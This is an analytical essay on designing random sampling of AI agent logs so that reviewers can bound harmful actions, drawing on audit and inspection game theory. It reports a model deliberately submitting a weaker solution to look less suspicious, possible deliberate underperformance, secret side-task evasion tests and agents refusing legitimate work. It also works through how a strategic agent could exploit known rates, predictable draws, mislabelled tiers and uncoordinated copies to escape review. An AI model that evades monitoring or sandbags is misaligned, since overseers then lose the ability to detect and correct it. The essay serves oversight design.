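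A company can use both methods if it keeps their results separate. It could set aside 2,000 of its 20,000 reviews for actions that Hodoscope suggests, treat those actions as a tier with a 100% sampling rate, and draw the other 18,000 at random from the rest of the log. If reviewers found no harmful actions in the random sample, the count bound would be about 165, compared with 148 if all 20,000 reviews were random. The bound is slightly looser, but reviewers get a good chance of discovering a kind of harm they would not have recognised.

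Such a discovery can also improve the bound indirectly, by showing reviewers what to look for and suggesting new seeds. Its effect on monitors is less predictable. When Zhong and colleagues added six examples from Hodoscope to the monitors' instructions, the share of cheating runs that GPT-4.1 detected rose from 36.3% to 43.7%, at a false alarm rate of 5%. The share for the stronger GPT-5.4-mini fell from 86.0% to 58.0%, perhaps because the examples drew its attention away from other kinds of cheating. A company that updates its monitor with such examples should repeat the seeded test rather than rely on the old sensitivity.

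## What an agent gains from knowing the sampling rates

A *strategic agent* chooses when and where to act harmfully based on what it knows about the review. The bounds for tiers hold against such an agent even if it knows every sampling rate, but they fail completely if it knows which actions reviewers will sample. The table lists four things that an agent might know.

| What the agent knows | Count bound | Harm-weighted bound | What the agent can do with it |
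|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers sample the log | Valid | Valid | Decide whether harm is worth the risk |
| The sampling rate in each tier | Valid | Valid | Act where reviewers look least |
| The rule that assigns actions to tiers | Valid | Valid only if every action's harm weight is right | Do serious harm through actions that the rule treats as minor |
| The draws | Worthless | Worthless | Keep every harmful action out of the sample |

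Both bounds hold even if an agent knows the sampling rates, because they already assume that harmful actions are where reviewers are least likely to find them. Under the uniform plan, which samples 2% of a million actions, the count bound therefore stays at 148.

If the agent knows which 20,000 actions will be drawn for review, it can keep those clean and make the other 980,000 harmful, and the review will find nothing. If it can foresee the draws for only one day of the month, it can still make all of that day's roughly 32,700 unsampled actions harmful without being caught. A clean review therefore can't rule out 32,700 harmful actions, compared with 148 if the draws had stayed secret.

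### Making the draw unpredictable

Election officials commonly use dice to select ballots at random. In Colorado, they roll ten-sided dice at a public meeting to get a 20-digit number, called a seed, and a published algorithm turns the seed into a list of ballots. Nobody can work out the list before the meeting because the algorithm needs the seed, and anyone can rerun the algorithm afterward to check that officials did not choose the ballots themselves.

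A company can do the same with an agent log:

1. It seals a copy of the closed log, as described earlier, and publishes a fingerprint of the copy.
2. It rolls the dice in front of witnesses.
3. It enters the digits into a published algorithm and reviews the actions on the resulting list.

The seed has to be long. Two ten-sided dice allow only 100 different samples, and anyone with the algorithm could compute them all beforehand. At a sampling rate of 2%, about 13% of the actions would appear in none of the 100 samples.

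If the sample is drawn after the log closes, no list of selected actions can leak while the agent is working. *Airline Passenger Screening Can Be Random* responds to a news report of a similar problem in airport security, where the bar code on a boarding pass could reveal whether its holder would get a full or a limited check. It suggests rolling a pair of dice at the checkpoint to decide. A company that reviews some actions before they run can't wait for the log to close, so it should likewise decide at the last moment whether to review each action, on a system that the agent can't read.

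A trial in Rajasthan, India, shows how much the predictability of checks can matter with people. Banerjee, Duflo and colleagues (2019), in *The Efficient Deployment of Police Resources*, randomly assigned police stations to run drunk-driving checkpoints either always at the single best location or in rotation among three locations. The trial covered 183 stations, according to J-PAL's *Deterring Drunk Driving in India*. Rotating checkpoints reduced night accidents by 17% and night deaths by 25%, while fixed ones had no significant effect. The researchers found clear evidence that drivers learned about the checks and changed their behaviour. Rotation also covered more roads, so the trial does not isolate the effect of surprise.

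### Where a strategic agent would act

Suppose an agent knows the sampling rates and wants to do a total of W units of harm without any reviewer finding out. In a tier sampled at rate f, where each action does w units, it needs W/w harmful actions, and all of them escape with probability

(1 − f)^(W/w)

This probability is highest in the tier where −ln(1 − f)/w is lowest. When sampling rates are low, that is roughly the tier with the lowest sampling rate relative to the harm each action can do.

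Take the earlier example, in which one action can do 100 units of harm in tier A, 10 in tier B and 1 in tier C. An agent that wants to do 100 units needs one action in A, ten in B or 100 in C. If reviewers recognise every harmful action they read, its chances of escaping are:

| Plan | All in tier A | All in tier B | All in tier C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform (2% everywhere) | **98%** | 82% | 13% |
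| Risk-based (100%, 4%, 0.3%) | 0% | 66% | **74%** |
| Best for harm (44.5%, 5.7%, 0.59%) | 56% | 56% | 56% |

Under the risk-based plan, an agent that acts in tier A without knowing the sampling rates is certain to be caught, while an agent that knows them moves to tier C and escapes 74% of the time. The harm-weighted bound is 997 in both cases.

Under the best plan, the agent gains nothing from knowing the rates, because it is equally likely to escape detection in every tier. A company with such a plan can publish its rates, which outsiders need to check the bound.

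The agent might also choose how many harmful actions to take. Suppose each one gives it a gain of g, and it loses everything if reviewers catch even one. Its expected gain from D harmful actions in a tier sampled at rate f is g × D × (1 − f)^D, which is largest when D = −1/ln(1 − f), or about 1/f. At a sampling rate of 2%, that is about 50 actions, with a 37% chance that all of them go undetected. The agent's expected gain is highest in the tier with the highest ratio of g to −ln(1 − f).

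The agent's gain may have little to do with the company's harm weights. An agent that wants computing time for its own purposes might value a minor action in tier C far more than a large payment in tier A. Under the best plan it would prefer tier C, but the bound of 509 would still hold. The company needs to know how much damage an action can do, but not what the agent wants.

### When a tier's label understates the harm

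Like the risk-based plan, the best plan depends on the harm weights being correct. Suppose tier C contains edits to minor settings files, and some of those files turn out to control payments. If any action in tier C could do 100 units of harm instead of 1, the best plan's harm-weighted bound would rise from 509 to 50,900. That is more than three times the uniform plan's bound, which would stay at 14,800 because it is already calculated with every harmful action at 100 units.

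It takes very few wrong labels to do this. If k actions in tier C can do 100 units of harm and the rest can do only 1, the best plan's bound is

100 × k + (509 − k) = 509 + 99k

for k up to 509. Ten wrong labels raise the bound to about 1,500, and 145 raise it above the uniform plan's 14,800. Those 145 would be about one in 5,500 of the actions in tier C.

The review can't easily rule out so few errors. If reviewers also check the label of every action they read in tier C and find no errors in the sample of 4,694, there could still be about 509 wrong labels among the 800,000. Ruling out 145 would take a sample of about 16,400 actions from that tier, which is most of the reviewers' total of 20,000.

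Enforcing the tier labels through access controls is more reliable. If the agent's credentials for tier C don't give it access to the payment system, no tier C action can make a payment, whatever the agent knows about the tiers. The rule that assigns actions to tiers should also use facts the agent can't alter, such as the amount the payment system recorded. If the rule relies on the agent's own description of an action, the agent can choose that action's sampling rate.

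### How people respond to uneven checking

In Spain, a special unit of the tax authority, with more auditors per taxpayer, monitors firms that report more than €6 million in annual revenue. Tax rates are the same above and below this threshold. Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez (2015), in *Under the Radar*, studied the accounts of Spanish firms from 1995 to 2007 and found that reported revenues clustered just below €6 million. They estimated that firms that moved below the threshold reduced their reported revenue by between €276,000 and €520,000.

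These firms may have sold less, or they may have reported less than they sold. At the line, spending on materials fell sharply as a share of revenue, while the share spent on wages rose. If firms had only cut production, both shares should have moved in the same direction, so Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez concluded that at least part of the response was false reporting. The response was also stronger in industries whose sales leave a longer paper trail, where extra auditors can discover more.

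*Distortion by Audit* (Gerardino, Litschig and Pomeranz, 2024) found that audits in Chile led public bodies to use fewer open auctions and more direct contracts with a chosen supplier, which auditors checked less. Direct contracting was allowed only in some circumstances, but the shift did not involve staying under a threshold. The government was encouraging auctions, and the national audit agency had expected its audits to help.

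The agency chose whom to audit partly by a secret score with cutoffs, so Gerardino and colleagues could compare bodies just above a cutoff with similar ones just below it. Those above were 16 to 19 percentage points more likely to be audited. They then spent 7 to 9 points less of their budget through auctions and 6 to 8 points more through direct contracts. They justified over half the increase in direct contracts as emergencies, a reason the agency knew was easy to abuse.

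To find out why, the agency conducted additional audits of 105 contracts and recorded every check. Auctions received more than twice as many checks as comparable direct contracts, and auditors found twice as many infractions in them. The audit manual listed 53 checks aimed mainly at auctions and four to seven aimed at direct contracts. Officials apparently learned from being audited that using an auction gave auditors more chances to catch them in a mistake.

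The size of this effect is uncertain. Being above the cutoff raised the chance of an audit by less than 20 percentage points, so a simple calculation would imply that each audit caused a shift of 38 to 49 percentage points away from auctions. Gerardino and colleagues consider that quite large and warn that the estimate is unreliable. The effect of being above the cutoff also fell by about half in the second year, perhaps because other public bodies had learned the same thing.

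The Chilean result matters for agents because the officials only had to notice which kind of work led to trouble. They didn't have to be corrupt or know the rates in advance. Training agents on reviewers' findings could produce the same shift, as the agents learn to prefer types of action that reviewers rarely examine. To avoid such a shift, Gerardino and colleagues suggest equalising the expected number of detected infractions and the resulting penalties across procedures. For agents, this would mean checking after each round of training whether the mix of actions has moved towards lightly sampled tiers.

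### Carnival Booth

Airport security provides a well-known argument against sampling by risk. From 1999, a US system called CAPS used a secret profile to choose some passengers for extra searches, along with a few chosen at random. *Carnival Booth* (Chakrabarti and Strauss, 2002) argued that this was less secure than choosing passengers only at random. Passengers could tell when they had been given an extra search, so a terrorist group could use harmless trips to learn which of its members did not fit the profile.

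Chakrabarti and Strauss compared two ways of searching 8% of passengers. In one, the airport chooses all 8% at random. In the other, it chooses 6% by profile and 2% at random, so an attacker who is sure not to fit the profile has only a 2% chance of an extra search. They assumed that an extra search catches an attacker 75% of the time and the ordinary check 25% of the time:

- random selection: 0.08 × 75% + 0.92 × 25% = 29%
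- profiling: 0.02 × 75% + 0.98 × 25% = 26%

The chance of an extra search falls by three quarters, but the chance of arrest falls by only three percentage points, because most arrests come from the ordinary check in both systems. In simulations, a group needed only a few harmless trips to do better against the profile than against random selection, even when the profile distinguished terrorists from other passengers quite well.

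Martonosi and Barnett (2006), in *How Effective Is Security Screening of Airline Passengers?*, objected that the argument assumes an unlimited supply of group members whose risk ratings are unrelated. Real groups are finite, and identifying one member may lead the authorities to others. They also pointed out that testing the system can discourage an attack. In their example, a lone attacker has a 60% chance of fitting the profile. He would succeed 15% of the time if he did and 80% of the time if he did not, and he attacks only if his chance of success is at least 25%. Without a test, he attacks and succeeds with probability

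0.60 × 15% + 0.40 × 80% = 41%

If he tests the system first and finds that he fits the profile, he gives up. He then succeeds only if he doesn't fit it, so his probability of success is 40% × 80% = 32%.

Both papers recommend improving the check that everyone receives. Chakrabarti and Strauss calculated that if the ordinary check caught 40% of attackers instead of 25%, random selection would catch 42.8% overall instead of 29%. Martonosi and Barnett found that a small improvement in the ordinary check helped more than an equal improvement in the profile, if the improvement also applied to the extra search. For agents, the closest equivalent to the ordinary check is a monitor that reads every action.

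The Carnival Booth argument depends on passengers noticing extra searches. A company can keep an agent from noticing extra review by having reviewers read a sealed copy of the log after the work is finished. Feedback can still reveal which actions they examined, for example if the company corrects the agent only for actions in certain tiers.

### Could separate copies act exactly once?

A company may run thousands of copies of an agent at once. If one copy did something harmful and the rest did nothing harmful, a sample would probably miss it. Anthropic argued in its April 2026 risk report on Claude Mythos Preview that this would be hard for copies to arrange, because for most risks each one decides more or less independently. If the model ever attacked, it would probably do so several times, giving monitors several chances to catch it.

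Suppose each copy acts harmfully with the same small probability, and the average number of harmful actions across all copies is μ. The number of harmful actions then follows a *Poisson distribution*, which describes how often rare, independent events occur. The probability of exactly one is μe^(−μ), which peaks at 1/e, or about 37%, when μ = 1. Even at the best rate, there is about a 63% chance of no harmful actions or at least two. Anthropic reports the same 63% for a large number of opportunities and more than 55% for three opportunities.

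The mathematics is right, but an agent that wants to escape detection doesn't have to act exactly once. Several harmful actions serve it just as well if nobody detects any of them. Let q be the probability that the company detects any given harmful action. The probability of no detections is e^(−qμ), which includes the case where no copy acts at all, with probability e^(−μ). The chance that at least one copy acts and nobody notices is therefore

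e^(−qμ) − e^(−μ)

This is highest when μ = −ln(q)/(1 − q), and its value there is

(1 − q) × q^(q/(1 − q))

If the copies could arrange for exactly one of them to act, the chance of escaping detection would be 1 − q. Comparing this with the chance when they can't coordinate shows how much the lack of coordination protects the company.

| Chance of detecting each harmful action (q) | Best chance of acting unseen, independent copies | Chance of acting unseen, exactly one action |
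|---|---|---|
| 90% | 3.9% | 10% |
| 63% | 17% | 37% |
| 50% | 25% | 50% |
| 10% | 70% | 90% |
| 2% | 90% | 98% |
| 0.2% | 98.6% | 99.8% |

The lack of coordination cuts the agent's best chance by more than half if the company detects 90% of harmful actions, but makes almost no difference if it detects 0.2%. The 63% row uses the overall sensitivity from the earlier example of a monitor, a filter and a human reviewer in sequence.

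Anthropic also argues that a model would be unlikely to control its rate of harmful actions precisely. Anthropic asked several models to perform a harmless action at a specified low rate. Mythos Preview and two earlier models could do so in some cases when the prompt gave them obvious help with randomising. Without that help, in more realistic settings, every model tested performed the action at a rate close to zero. Mythos Preview did worse than the two earlier models, though Anthropic could not rule out that it was deliberately underperforming.

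The agent also needs much less precision in choosing its average number of harmful actions when detection is poor. At q = 0.2%, any average between 3 and 60 gives at least an 88% chance of acting unseen. At q = 90%, the best average is about one, which gives a 3.9% chance, and an average of five gives only 0.4%.

The exactly-once argument therefore works only where detection is already good. Anthropic believes its detection is good for most of the risks it considered, but its coverage varies. One of its main monitors examines 25% of the exchanges that involve actions in the most common agent software, but only 0.2% of some other internal traffic that shows signs of tool use. Other monitors cover part of the remainder, so 0.2% is not the overall detection rate there. Anthropic also makes an exception for attacks in which the first harmful action changes the model or its instructions to discourage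 further harmful actions, because the copies then no longer decide independently.

### What current models know about review

There is little public evidence on whether models think about how companies sample their work. Anthropic acknowledges that a model with enough understanding of its situation could in principle predict some of the gaps in its monitoring. But when the company asked Mythos Preview and earlier models to guess the most important weaknesses, they did not name these gaps. Anthropic therefore assumes that the model would not seek out the gaps, and treats them much like random sampling, as a fixed reduction in the share of harmful actions it detects.

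That conclusion relies on the models' answers being complete, and a model that wanted to exploit a gap would have a reason not to mention it. Anthropic left the details out of the public report to keep them out of future training data, and says that its protections rely "to a significant extent on security by obscurity". A random sample with known rates doesn't need this secrecy, because its bound holds even if the agent knows the rates. Only the draws have to stay secret until the log is closed.

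Some evidence suggests that models take observers into account. In one transcript, Mythos Preview had several solutions to a research test, all unfairly good, and deliberately submitted a lower-scoring one to look less suspicious. When Anthropic suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test in a separate experiment, some kinds of misbehaviour increased modestly, especially cooperation with harmful instructions, while the effects on deception and power-seeking were limited. This suggests that recognising a test somewhat influenced the model's behaviour.

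An agent can take an observer into account more easily than it can judge when the observer will miss something. Anthropic told Mythos Preview to attempt a secret side task only when it was confident it would go unnoticed. On one set of tasks, the model made an attempt on only one task and escaped notice about 35% of the time, much more often than usual. On another set, the same instruction led it to attempt fewer tasks and succeed less often when it tried. Anthropic concluded that the model could not reliably recognise good opportunities, although the tests did not closely match the real situations Anthropic was worried about.

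In the *AGENT-RISK* experiments, Zhao and colleagues directly tested what happens when an agent learns about a check. They ran the same 400 tasks with no gate, with a gate that the agent did not know about, and with the same gate announced in the agent's instructions. The gate ended a run if the monitor's score was too high. It stopped 153 runs when the agent did not know about it and 181 when it did, a difference of 7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 2 to 12). Harm occurred in 10 of the 400 runs in each of the three conditions.

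The agent was not trying to evade oversight, and the announcement changed its behaviour without helping it avoid the gate. Zhao and colleagues could not tell whether the agent responded to the meaning of the announcement or to the extra words in its instructions. Either way, estimates from logs recorded before the announcement were too low for how often the announced gate would stop the agent. A company that tells its agents about a new review should therefore start a fresh count from the announcement, as it would after changing the model.

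## Setting sampling rates against a strategic agent

An agent that knows the sampling rates can act wherever they suit it best, so a company should choose its rates with that response in mind. Economists call this a *Stackelberg game*, after Heinrich von Stackelberg, who used it in 1934 to study competing firms. One player, the leader, commits to a strategy, and the other, the follower, sees it and chooses its own best response. In sampled review, the company commits to a rate for each tier, but not to which actions it will review, and the agent then decides where to act harmfully, if at all. To find the best rates, the company works out how the agent would respond to each possible set of rates, then picks the set with the least bad outcome.

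### Audit games

Blocki, Christin and colleagues (2013), in *Audit Games*, applied this idea to organisations such as hospitals, whose employees may look up patients' records without a good reason. The hospital has several *targets* to watch but can inspect only one, which it draws at random with chosen probabilities. It also sets a punishment x. An employee who knows all this picks one target. If inspectors check target i with probability p, the employee expects

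p × (payoff if inspected − x) + (1 − p) × payoff if not inspected

A violation harms the hospital less if the hospital finds it than if a journalist or regulator does. Harsh penalties also harm the hospital by making the workplace fearful and less productive.

To solve the game, the hospital supposes that the employee will choose target 1, then finds the probabilities and punishment that are best for the hospital while still making target 1 the employee's best choice. It repeats this for every target and keeps the best result. The calculation is difficult because it multiplies the probabilities by the punishment, but Blocki and colleagues found a reasonably fast method that comes as close to the optimum as the user wants.

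In an invented example, an employee could sell one record for $1,000 or another for $400. The hospital loses whatever the employee gains, and the employee gets nothing if the record sold is inspected. Without a fine, the hospital should inspect the first record with probability 71% and the second with probability 29%, so that the employee expects $286 from selling either. If there were a third record worth $100, the hospital should never inspect it, because even a certain $100 is less than $286. With a fine of $632 and inspection probabilities of 61% and 39% for the two valuable records, the employee would expect to gain nothing from selling either.

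Blocki and colleagues proved that the best solution with punishment is similar, in that every other target is either exactly as attractive as the one the employee chooses or gets no inspections.

Their follow-up, *Audit Games with Multiple Defender Resources* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2014), allows for several inspectors who can each check only some of the targets. Reviewers of agent logs can be restricted in the same way. If only two reviewers understand cryptography, the company can review only as many cryptographic changes as those two have time for, even if other reviewers are free.

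### Alerts and claims

At Vanderbilt University Medical Center, staff open records about 1.8 million times on a working day, which produces more than 30,000 alerts, far more than the privacy officers can investigate. Yan, Li and colleagues (2018), in *Get Your Workload in Order*, studied which alerts to check first. In their model, the auditor limits the work spent on each type of alert, picks the order of the types at random, and works through them until the budget runs out. Potential attackers know the limits and the probability of each order, but not which order was picked. Each chooses one record to open or decides not to attack.

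The researchers tested their method on seven types of alert from the hospital's logs, such as an employee opening the record of someone with the same surname or address. The auditor's loss fell to zero when the auditor could check 90 alerts a day, about a fifth of the average daily total, because attacking was no longer worthwhile for any simulated attacker. Always checking the most damaging types first did very poorly because attackers could predict which alerts the auditor would never reach.

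That result depends on attackers wanting to avoid being caught. Yan and colleagues set the penalty at 15 and the gains between 10 and 27, and they acknowledge these numbers were ad hoc. They also assumed fully rational attackers who each finish an attack in a single step. In this model, an access that raises no alert can't be caught, just as reviewers who read only flagged actions never see the unflagged ones.

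Das, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Optimally Auditing Adversarial Agents*, studied a different problem. Their "agents" are not AI systems but people or firms that may make false claims, for instance about their savings when they apply for benefits. An agency announces how often it will audit each type of claim. The claimants respond, and if several responses are equally good for them, the agency assumes the one that is worst for itself. A false claim is worth

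payment − probability of audit × penalty

Das and colleagues assume that an audit always exposes a false claim and that the penalty is at least as large as the payment.

One of their examples shows why auditing at exactly the break-even rate is risky. An honest claimant gets 1, a false claim gets 2, and the penalty is 4. At an audit rate of 25%, lying and honesty have the same expected payoff, so the agency must assume that everyone who could gain by lying does so. The agency's payoff is then 0.25. Just above 25%, everyone is honest and its payoff jumps to almost 1.875. The advice is therefore to audit slightly above the break-even rate, though no single rate is best.

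Das and colleagues also found that waiting to see the claims before setting the rates gives the agency no advantage, as long as penalties don't rise proportionally faster than payments. If the agency doubles the penalty, it can halve the audit rate without changing claimants' incentives. To minimize the largest gain from lying on a fixed budget, the agency should start with the most tempting claims and work down. When all false claims are equally tempting, this gives every claim the same audit rate.

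### One harmful act in three tiers

The same method works for the three-tier log from the earlier sections. The company can review 20,000 of a million actions. A single action can do up to 100 units of harm in tier A (10,000 actions), 10 in tier B (190,000) and 1 in tier C (800,000). Suppose the agent will act harmfully only once, and wants to do as much undetected harm as it can. In a tier with harm weight w and sampling rate f, it expects to do

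w × (1 − f)

The company wants the highest of these three numbers to be as low as possible, which is called a *minimax* solution. It can find the rates as follows:

1. It spends 9,000 reviews on tier A. This raises the rate there to 90% and lowers the expected undetected harm from 100 to 10, the same as in tier B with no review.
2. It divides the other 11,000 reviews between A and B so that the figure falls equally in both. It ends at 9.42, with rates of 90.6% in tier A and 5.8% in tier B.
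3. It spends nothing on tier C, where even a certain escape does only 1 unit of harm. Reviewing tier C would become worthwhile only if the company could read more than 180,900 actions.

This is the best plan against a single harmful act, but it reviews nothing in tier C, so all 800,000 actions there could be harmful without any reviewer finding out. An agent that took ten harmful actions in tier C would do 10 units of harm with no risk of detection, which is more than it could expect to do with one act in another tier.

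A *floor rate*, a minimum sampling rate for every tier, fixes this. With a floor of 0.3%, tier C gets 2,400 reviews, nearly all of them taken from tier B. The rates for tiers A, B and C become 90.5%, 4.5% and 0.3%, and the expected undetected harm from one act rises only from 9.42 to 9.55. If all the samples are clean, the harm-weighted bound falls from about 800,000 to 997.

| Plan | Rates in A, B and C | Most undetected harm expected from one act | Harm-weighted bound |
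|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 2%, 2%, 2% | 98 | 14,800 |
| Risk-based | 100%, 4%, 0.3% | 9.6 | 997 |
| Best for many acts | 44.5%, 5.7%, 0.59% | 55.5 | 509 |
| Best for one act | 90.6%, 5.8%, 0% | 9.4 | about 800,000 |
| Best for one act, with a floor | 90.5%, 4.5%, 0.3% | 9.5 | 997 |

Under the best plan for an agent that takes many harmful actions, the company reviews less than half of tier A, because an agent that repeats itself there is soon caught. Three harmful actions in tier A would all escape review only 17% of the time. An agent that acts once doesn't face this growing risk, so the company has to review each tier A action with high probability. In tier C, one harmful action hardly matters but hundreds do, and a low review rate is enough to catch an agent that takes hundreds.

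The company therefore has to decide which danger worries it more. The risk-based plan it started with is a good compromise, and it protects against a single act almost as well as the plan with a floor.

### How high the floor should be

A higher floor also helps if the company has put some dangerous actions in the wrong tier. Suppose a mislabelled action could do W units of harm, and the company wants a clean review to rule out more than H units in total from such actions. The formula for the sampling rate in a tier then gives the floor:

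floor = 1 − 0.05^(W/H)

With W = 100 and H = 30,000, the floor is about 1%. The table shows what happens as the floor rises and the company uses the remaining reviews to protect against a single act.

| Floor | Rates in A, B and C | Most undetected harm expected from one act, if labels are right | Harm-weighted bound if labels are right | Harm-weighted bound if any action could do 100 units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
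| 0% | 90.6%, 5.8%, 0% | 9.4 | about 800,000 | about 80 million |
| 0.3% | 90.5%, 4.5%, 0.3% | 9.5 | 997 | 99,700 |
| 1% | 90.2%, 1.6%, 1% | 9.8 | 1,890 | 29,800 |
| 1.5% | 51.5%, 1.5%, 1.5% | 48.5 | 1,980 | 19,800 |
| 2% | 2%, 2%, 2% | 98 | 14,800 | 14,800 |

Up to a floor of about 1.1%, the extra reviews for tier C come almost entirely from tier B. Above that, tier B is at the floor too, so the reviews have to come from tier A, and protection against a single serious act quickly disappears. A floor of about 1% looks sensible for this log if the company has real doubts about its labels, and 0.3% if it doesn't.

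Uniform sampling is the safest choice when the company has no trustworthy information about which actions can do the most harm. The company then has to give every action a weight of 100, so it samples them all at the same rate.

Uniform sampling has only a small advantage if the main fear is a single harmful act, though. If an agent finds one mislabelled action in tier C, the expected undetected harm is 99.7 units under the plan with a 0.3% floor and 98 under uniform sampling. If the labels are right, the figures are 9.55 and 98. Uniform sampling therefore gives lower expected harm only if the company is more than 98% sure that the agent can find a mislabelled action. No affordable sampling rate gives much chance of catching one such action, so access controls are the better protection.

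### Inspection games

Much of this theory comes from arms control. In the early 1960s, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency commissioned studies of how to inspect a country that might cheat on a treaty. Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation published an early *inspection game* in 1962. In it, an inspector has a few visits to spread over a larger number of periods. The other side can see each visit and may commit a violation in one of the periods. The inspector catches the violation if a visit falls in the same period.

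*Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) generalised this to several violations with different rewards. Suppose there are three periods and one visit, and the inspected party loses as much by being caught as it gains from a successful violation. The inspector should visit in the first period with probability 25%, the second with 25% and the third with 50%. The last period gets more because the inspected party can cheat safely once the visit is over. If being caught ends the game but carries no other penalty, the inspector should choose each period with equal probability.

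If the penalty for each violation is proportional to its reward, the inspector doesn't need to know how many violations the other side is planning or what each is worth. This is useful for a company that doesn't know its agents' goals.

An inspector who publicly commits to random visits can also do better than one who doesn't, as Michael Maschler noticed in 1966. Von Stengel shows that the inspected party then obeys the rules while any visits remain and starts violating them after the last one. A company should therefore never let an agent discover that reviewers have finished for the month. Sampling from a closed log avoids this problem because the agent has no visits to count.

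Avenhaus (2004), in *Applications of Inspection Games*, explains why commitment matters when inspections can cause false alarms. If a country always obeyed, every alarm would be false and the inspector would prefer to stop inspecting, but then the country could cheat. Committing to continue inspections prevents this. A company may be similarly tempted to cut its reviews after a long run of clean samples.

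Arms control officials have also complained that analysts always assume a country might cheat on a treaty it has just signed. Avenhaus replies that analysts have to work out what a country would gain by cheating in order to show that obeying is its best choice. Likewise, a company can plan for a strategic agent without believing that it has one.

Nuclear safeguards, the checks that countries are not diverting nuclear material, are the best-known application of inspection games. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) describes two central problems: checking a plant's material balance and verifying the data its operator reports. Both are ordinary statistical testing problems, except that the operator may have manipulated the data. The IAEA's rule for sampling containers, which gave the best rates for many harmful acts, belongs to this tradition. *Statistical Criteria for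 Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) assumes that inspectors tell the operator their procedures in advance, so the operator is like an agent that knows the sampling rates.

### Sampling in proportion to suspicion

A well-known result from 2009 seems to give different advice, but it answers a different question. Press, in *Strong profiling is not mathematically optimal for discovering rare malfeasors*, considers a search for one guilty person in a population of N. The searcher knows each person's probability p of being guilty, and each check picks someone at random with probability q. Nobody keeps a record of who has already been checked, as at an airport checkpoint that the same travellers pass through repeatedly. On average, the number of checks needed to find the guilty person is

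Σ p/q, added up over everyone

If everyone has the same chance of selection, q is 1/N and the total is N. If q is proportional to suspicion, so that q = p, every term equals 1 and the total is again N. Sampling in proportion to suspicion is therefore no faster than ignoring suspicion, because the searcher keeps checking the same suspicious but innocent people. The best rule makes q proportional to the square root of p.

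Suppose a company has 100 projects and thinks 10 of them are each nine times as likely as any of the others to contain the one harmful agent. Uniform sampling and sampling in proportion to suspicion both take 100 checks on average to find the agent. With the square-root rule, reviewers check a suspicious project three times as often as an ordinary one and need 80 checks on average. If they kept a list and checked each project at most once, starting with the suspicious ones, they would need about 30.

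Reviewers of agent logs can usually keep such a list, so the waste that Press describes mainly affects companies that repeatedly sample the same agents or projects. Press also considers a searcher who may fail to recognise the guilty person. In that case, q should be proportional to the square root of the ratio of p to sensitivity. If reviewers have a sensitivity of 25% for one kind of project and 100% for another that is equally suspicious, they should check the first kind twice as often.

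The rule needs accurate probabilities, which Scientific American's *Face Value* says are hard to get. The rule also assumes these probabilities stay the same whatever the searcher does. A strategic agent would break that assumption by moving to the projects that reviewers check least.

| Work | Does the wrongdoer respond to the checks? | What it assumes about being caught |
|---|---|---|
| Dresher and von Stengel | Yes, and can count the visits | The game ends, with or without a further penalty |
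| Blocki and colleagues | Yes, after seeing the probabilities | The auditor chooses the punishment |
| Yan and colleagues | Yes, after seeing the odds and the maximums | A fixed penalty |
| Das and colleagues | Yes, in the way that is worst for the agency | A penalty at least as large as the payment |
| Press | No | The search ends |

### Secret, published and varying rates

Blocki and colleagues favour public audit rules because a system should stay secure when its opponents know how it works, which is also why cryptographers publish their algorithms. An auditor who commits to a strategy also does at least as well as in any equilibrium where both sides choose at the same time. Outsiders need the sampling rates to check the bound, and a company that keeps the rates secret may wrongly assume that its agents haven't worked them out.

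Secrecy can help because an uninformed agent may make a mistake. Under the risk-based plan, for example, it may act in tier A and be caught, whereas an informed agent can expect to do 9.6 units of undetected harm in tier B. Publication can also reveal to the agent an error in the company's plan, such as a tier with a rate of zero or a harm weight that is far too low.

How much these arguments matter depends on the sampling plan. With rates of 90.5%, 4.5% and 0.3%, an agent planning one harmful act has the same expected undetected harm, 9.55, in tiers A and B, so learning the rates doesn't help it do better than simply choosing tier A. A company with such a plan loses little by publishing it. If the company is unsure of its harm weights, it could give the rates to an outside auditor immediately and publish them after the month ends.

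Some companies might prefer to vary the rates at random. This doesn't change the chance that a single harmful action is reviewed, as long as the agent can't tell which rate applies, because only the average rate matters. But it can make it much more likely that many harmful actions all escape review. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 harmful actions in tier C in one week. At a constant rate of 0.3%, the chance that all of them escape is 5%. If the company flips a coin each week between 0% and 0.6%, the average rate is the same, but the chance that all of them escape is 50%. The company also can't bound the rate of undetected harmful actions in a week with no review.

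Random variation is more useful when reviewers can't cover everything at once. Yan and colleagues therefore randomised the order of alert types so that no type was always last. A company can combine the two approaches by keeping a constant minimum sampling rate in every tier and assigning the remaining reviews by lottery. The agent then can't predict where the extra reviews will go, and the bound for each tier is never worse than the minimum rate allows.

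### Does punishment deter an AI agent?

Most of these models assume that the wrongdoer doesn't want to be caught. Avenhaus gives the simplest version, for ticket checks on public transport. Passengers have no reason to dodge the fare if the chance of a check is at least the fare divided by the fine. With a €3 ticket and a €60 fine, the threshold is 5%.

More generally, if an undetected violation gains d and a detected one costs b, detection deters the violation only if its probability is higher than

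d / (d + b)

If reviewers recognise every harmful action they see, sampling at rate f deters a strategic agent only when the loss from being caught is more than (1 − f)/f times the gain. In tier A, sampled at 90.5%, a loss of about a tenth of the gain is enough. The required loss rises to 21 times the gain in tier B at 4.5%, 49 times under the uniform plan and 332 times in tier C at the floor rate of 0.3%. Penalties that large are hard to impose even on people.

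It isn't clear what would count as a penalty for an AI agent. A company can stop the run, withdraw access to tools, undo the agent's work, or retire the model. These measures deter the agent only if it cares about something they take away. An agent whose goal spans many runs might want to avoid being retired, but one that only wants to finish today's task has nothing to lose from a review next week, because its run will already be over.

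Retraining changes what the model tends to do, so it can reduce harmful actions even if the model has no preference about being caught. But the model may mainly learn to prefer lightly checked actions, as the Chilean officials did.

Punishment also burdens the company. In their second paper, Blocki and colleagues count the spare staff an employer needs in case it has to suspend someone. A company that suspends agents would need spare capacity too. Agents trained to avoid findings might also refuse legitimate work that looks suspicious.

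If an agent is indifferent to being caught, auditing does not deter it in some of the models. In the model of Das and colleagues, when the penalty is zero, everyone makes the most profitable false claim, whatever the audit rate. In the ticket example, no frequency of checks persuades anyone to pay. In Blocki and colleagues' game, punishment no longer has any effect, but the auditor can still use the model to decide where to look. In von Stengel's game, being caught ends the violations even without a further penalty, and the best choice is then to visit at equally likely times.

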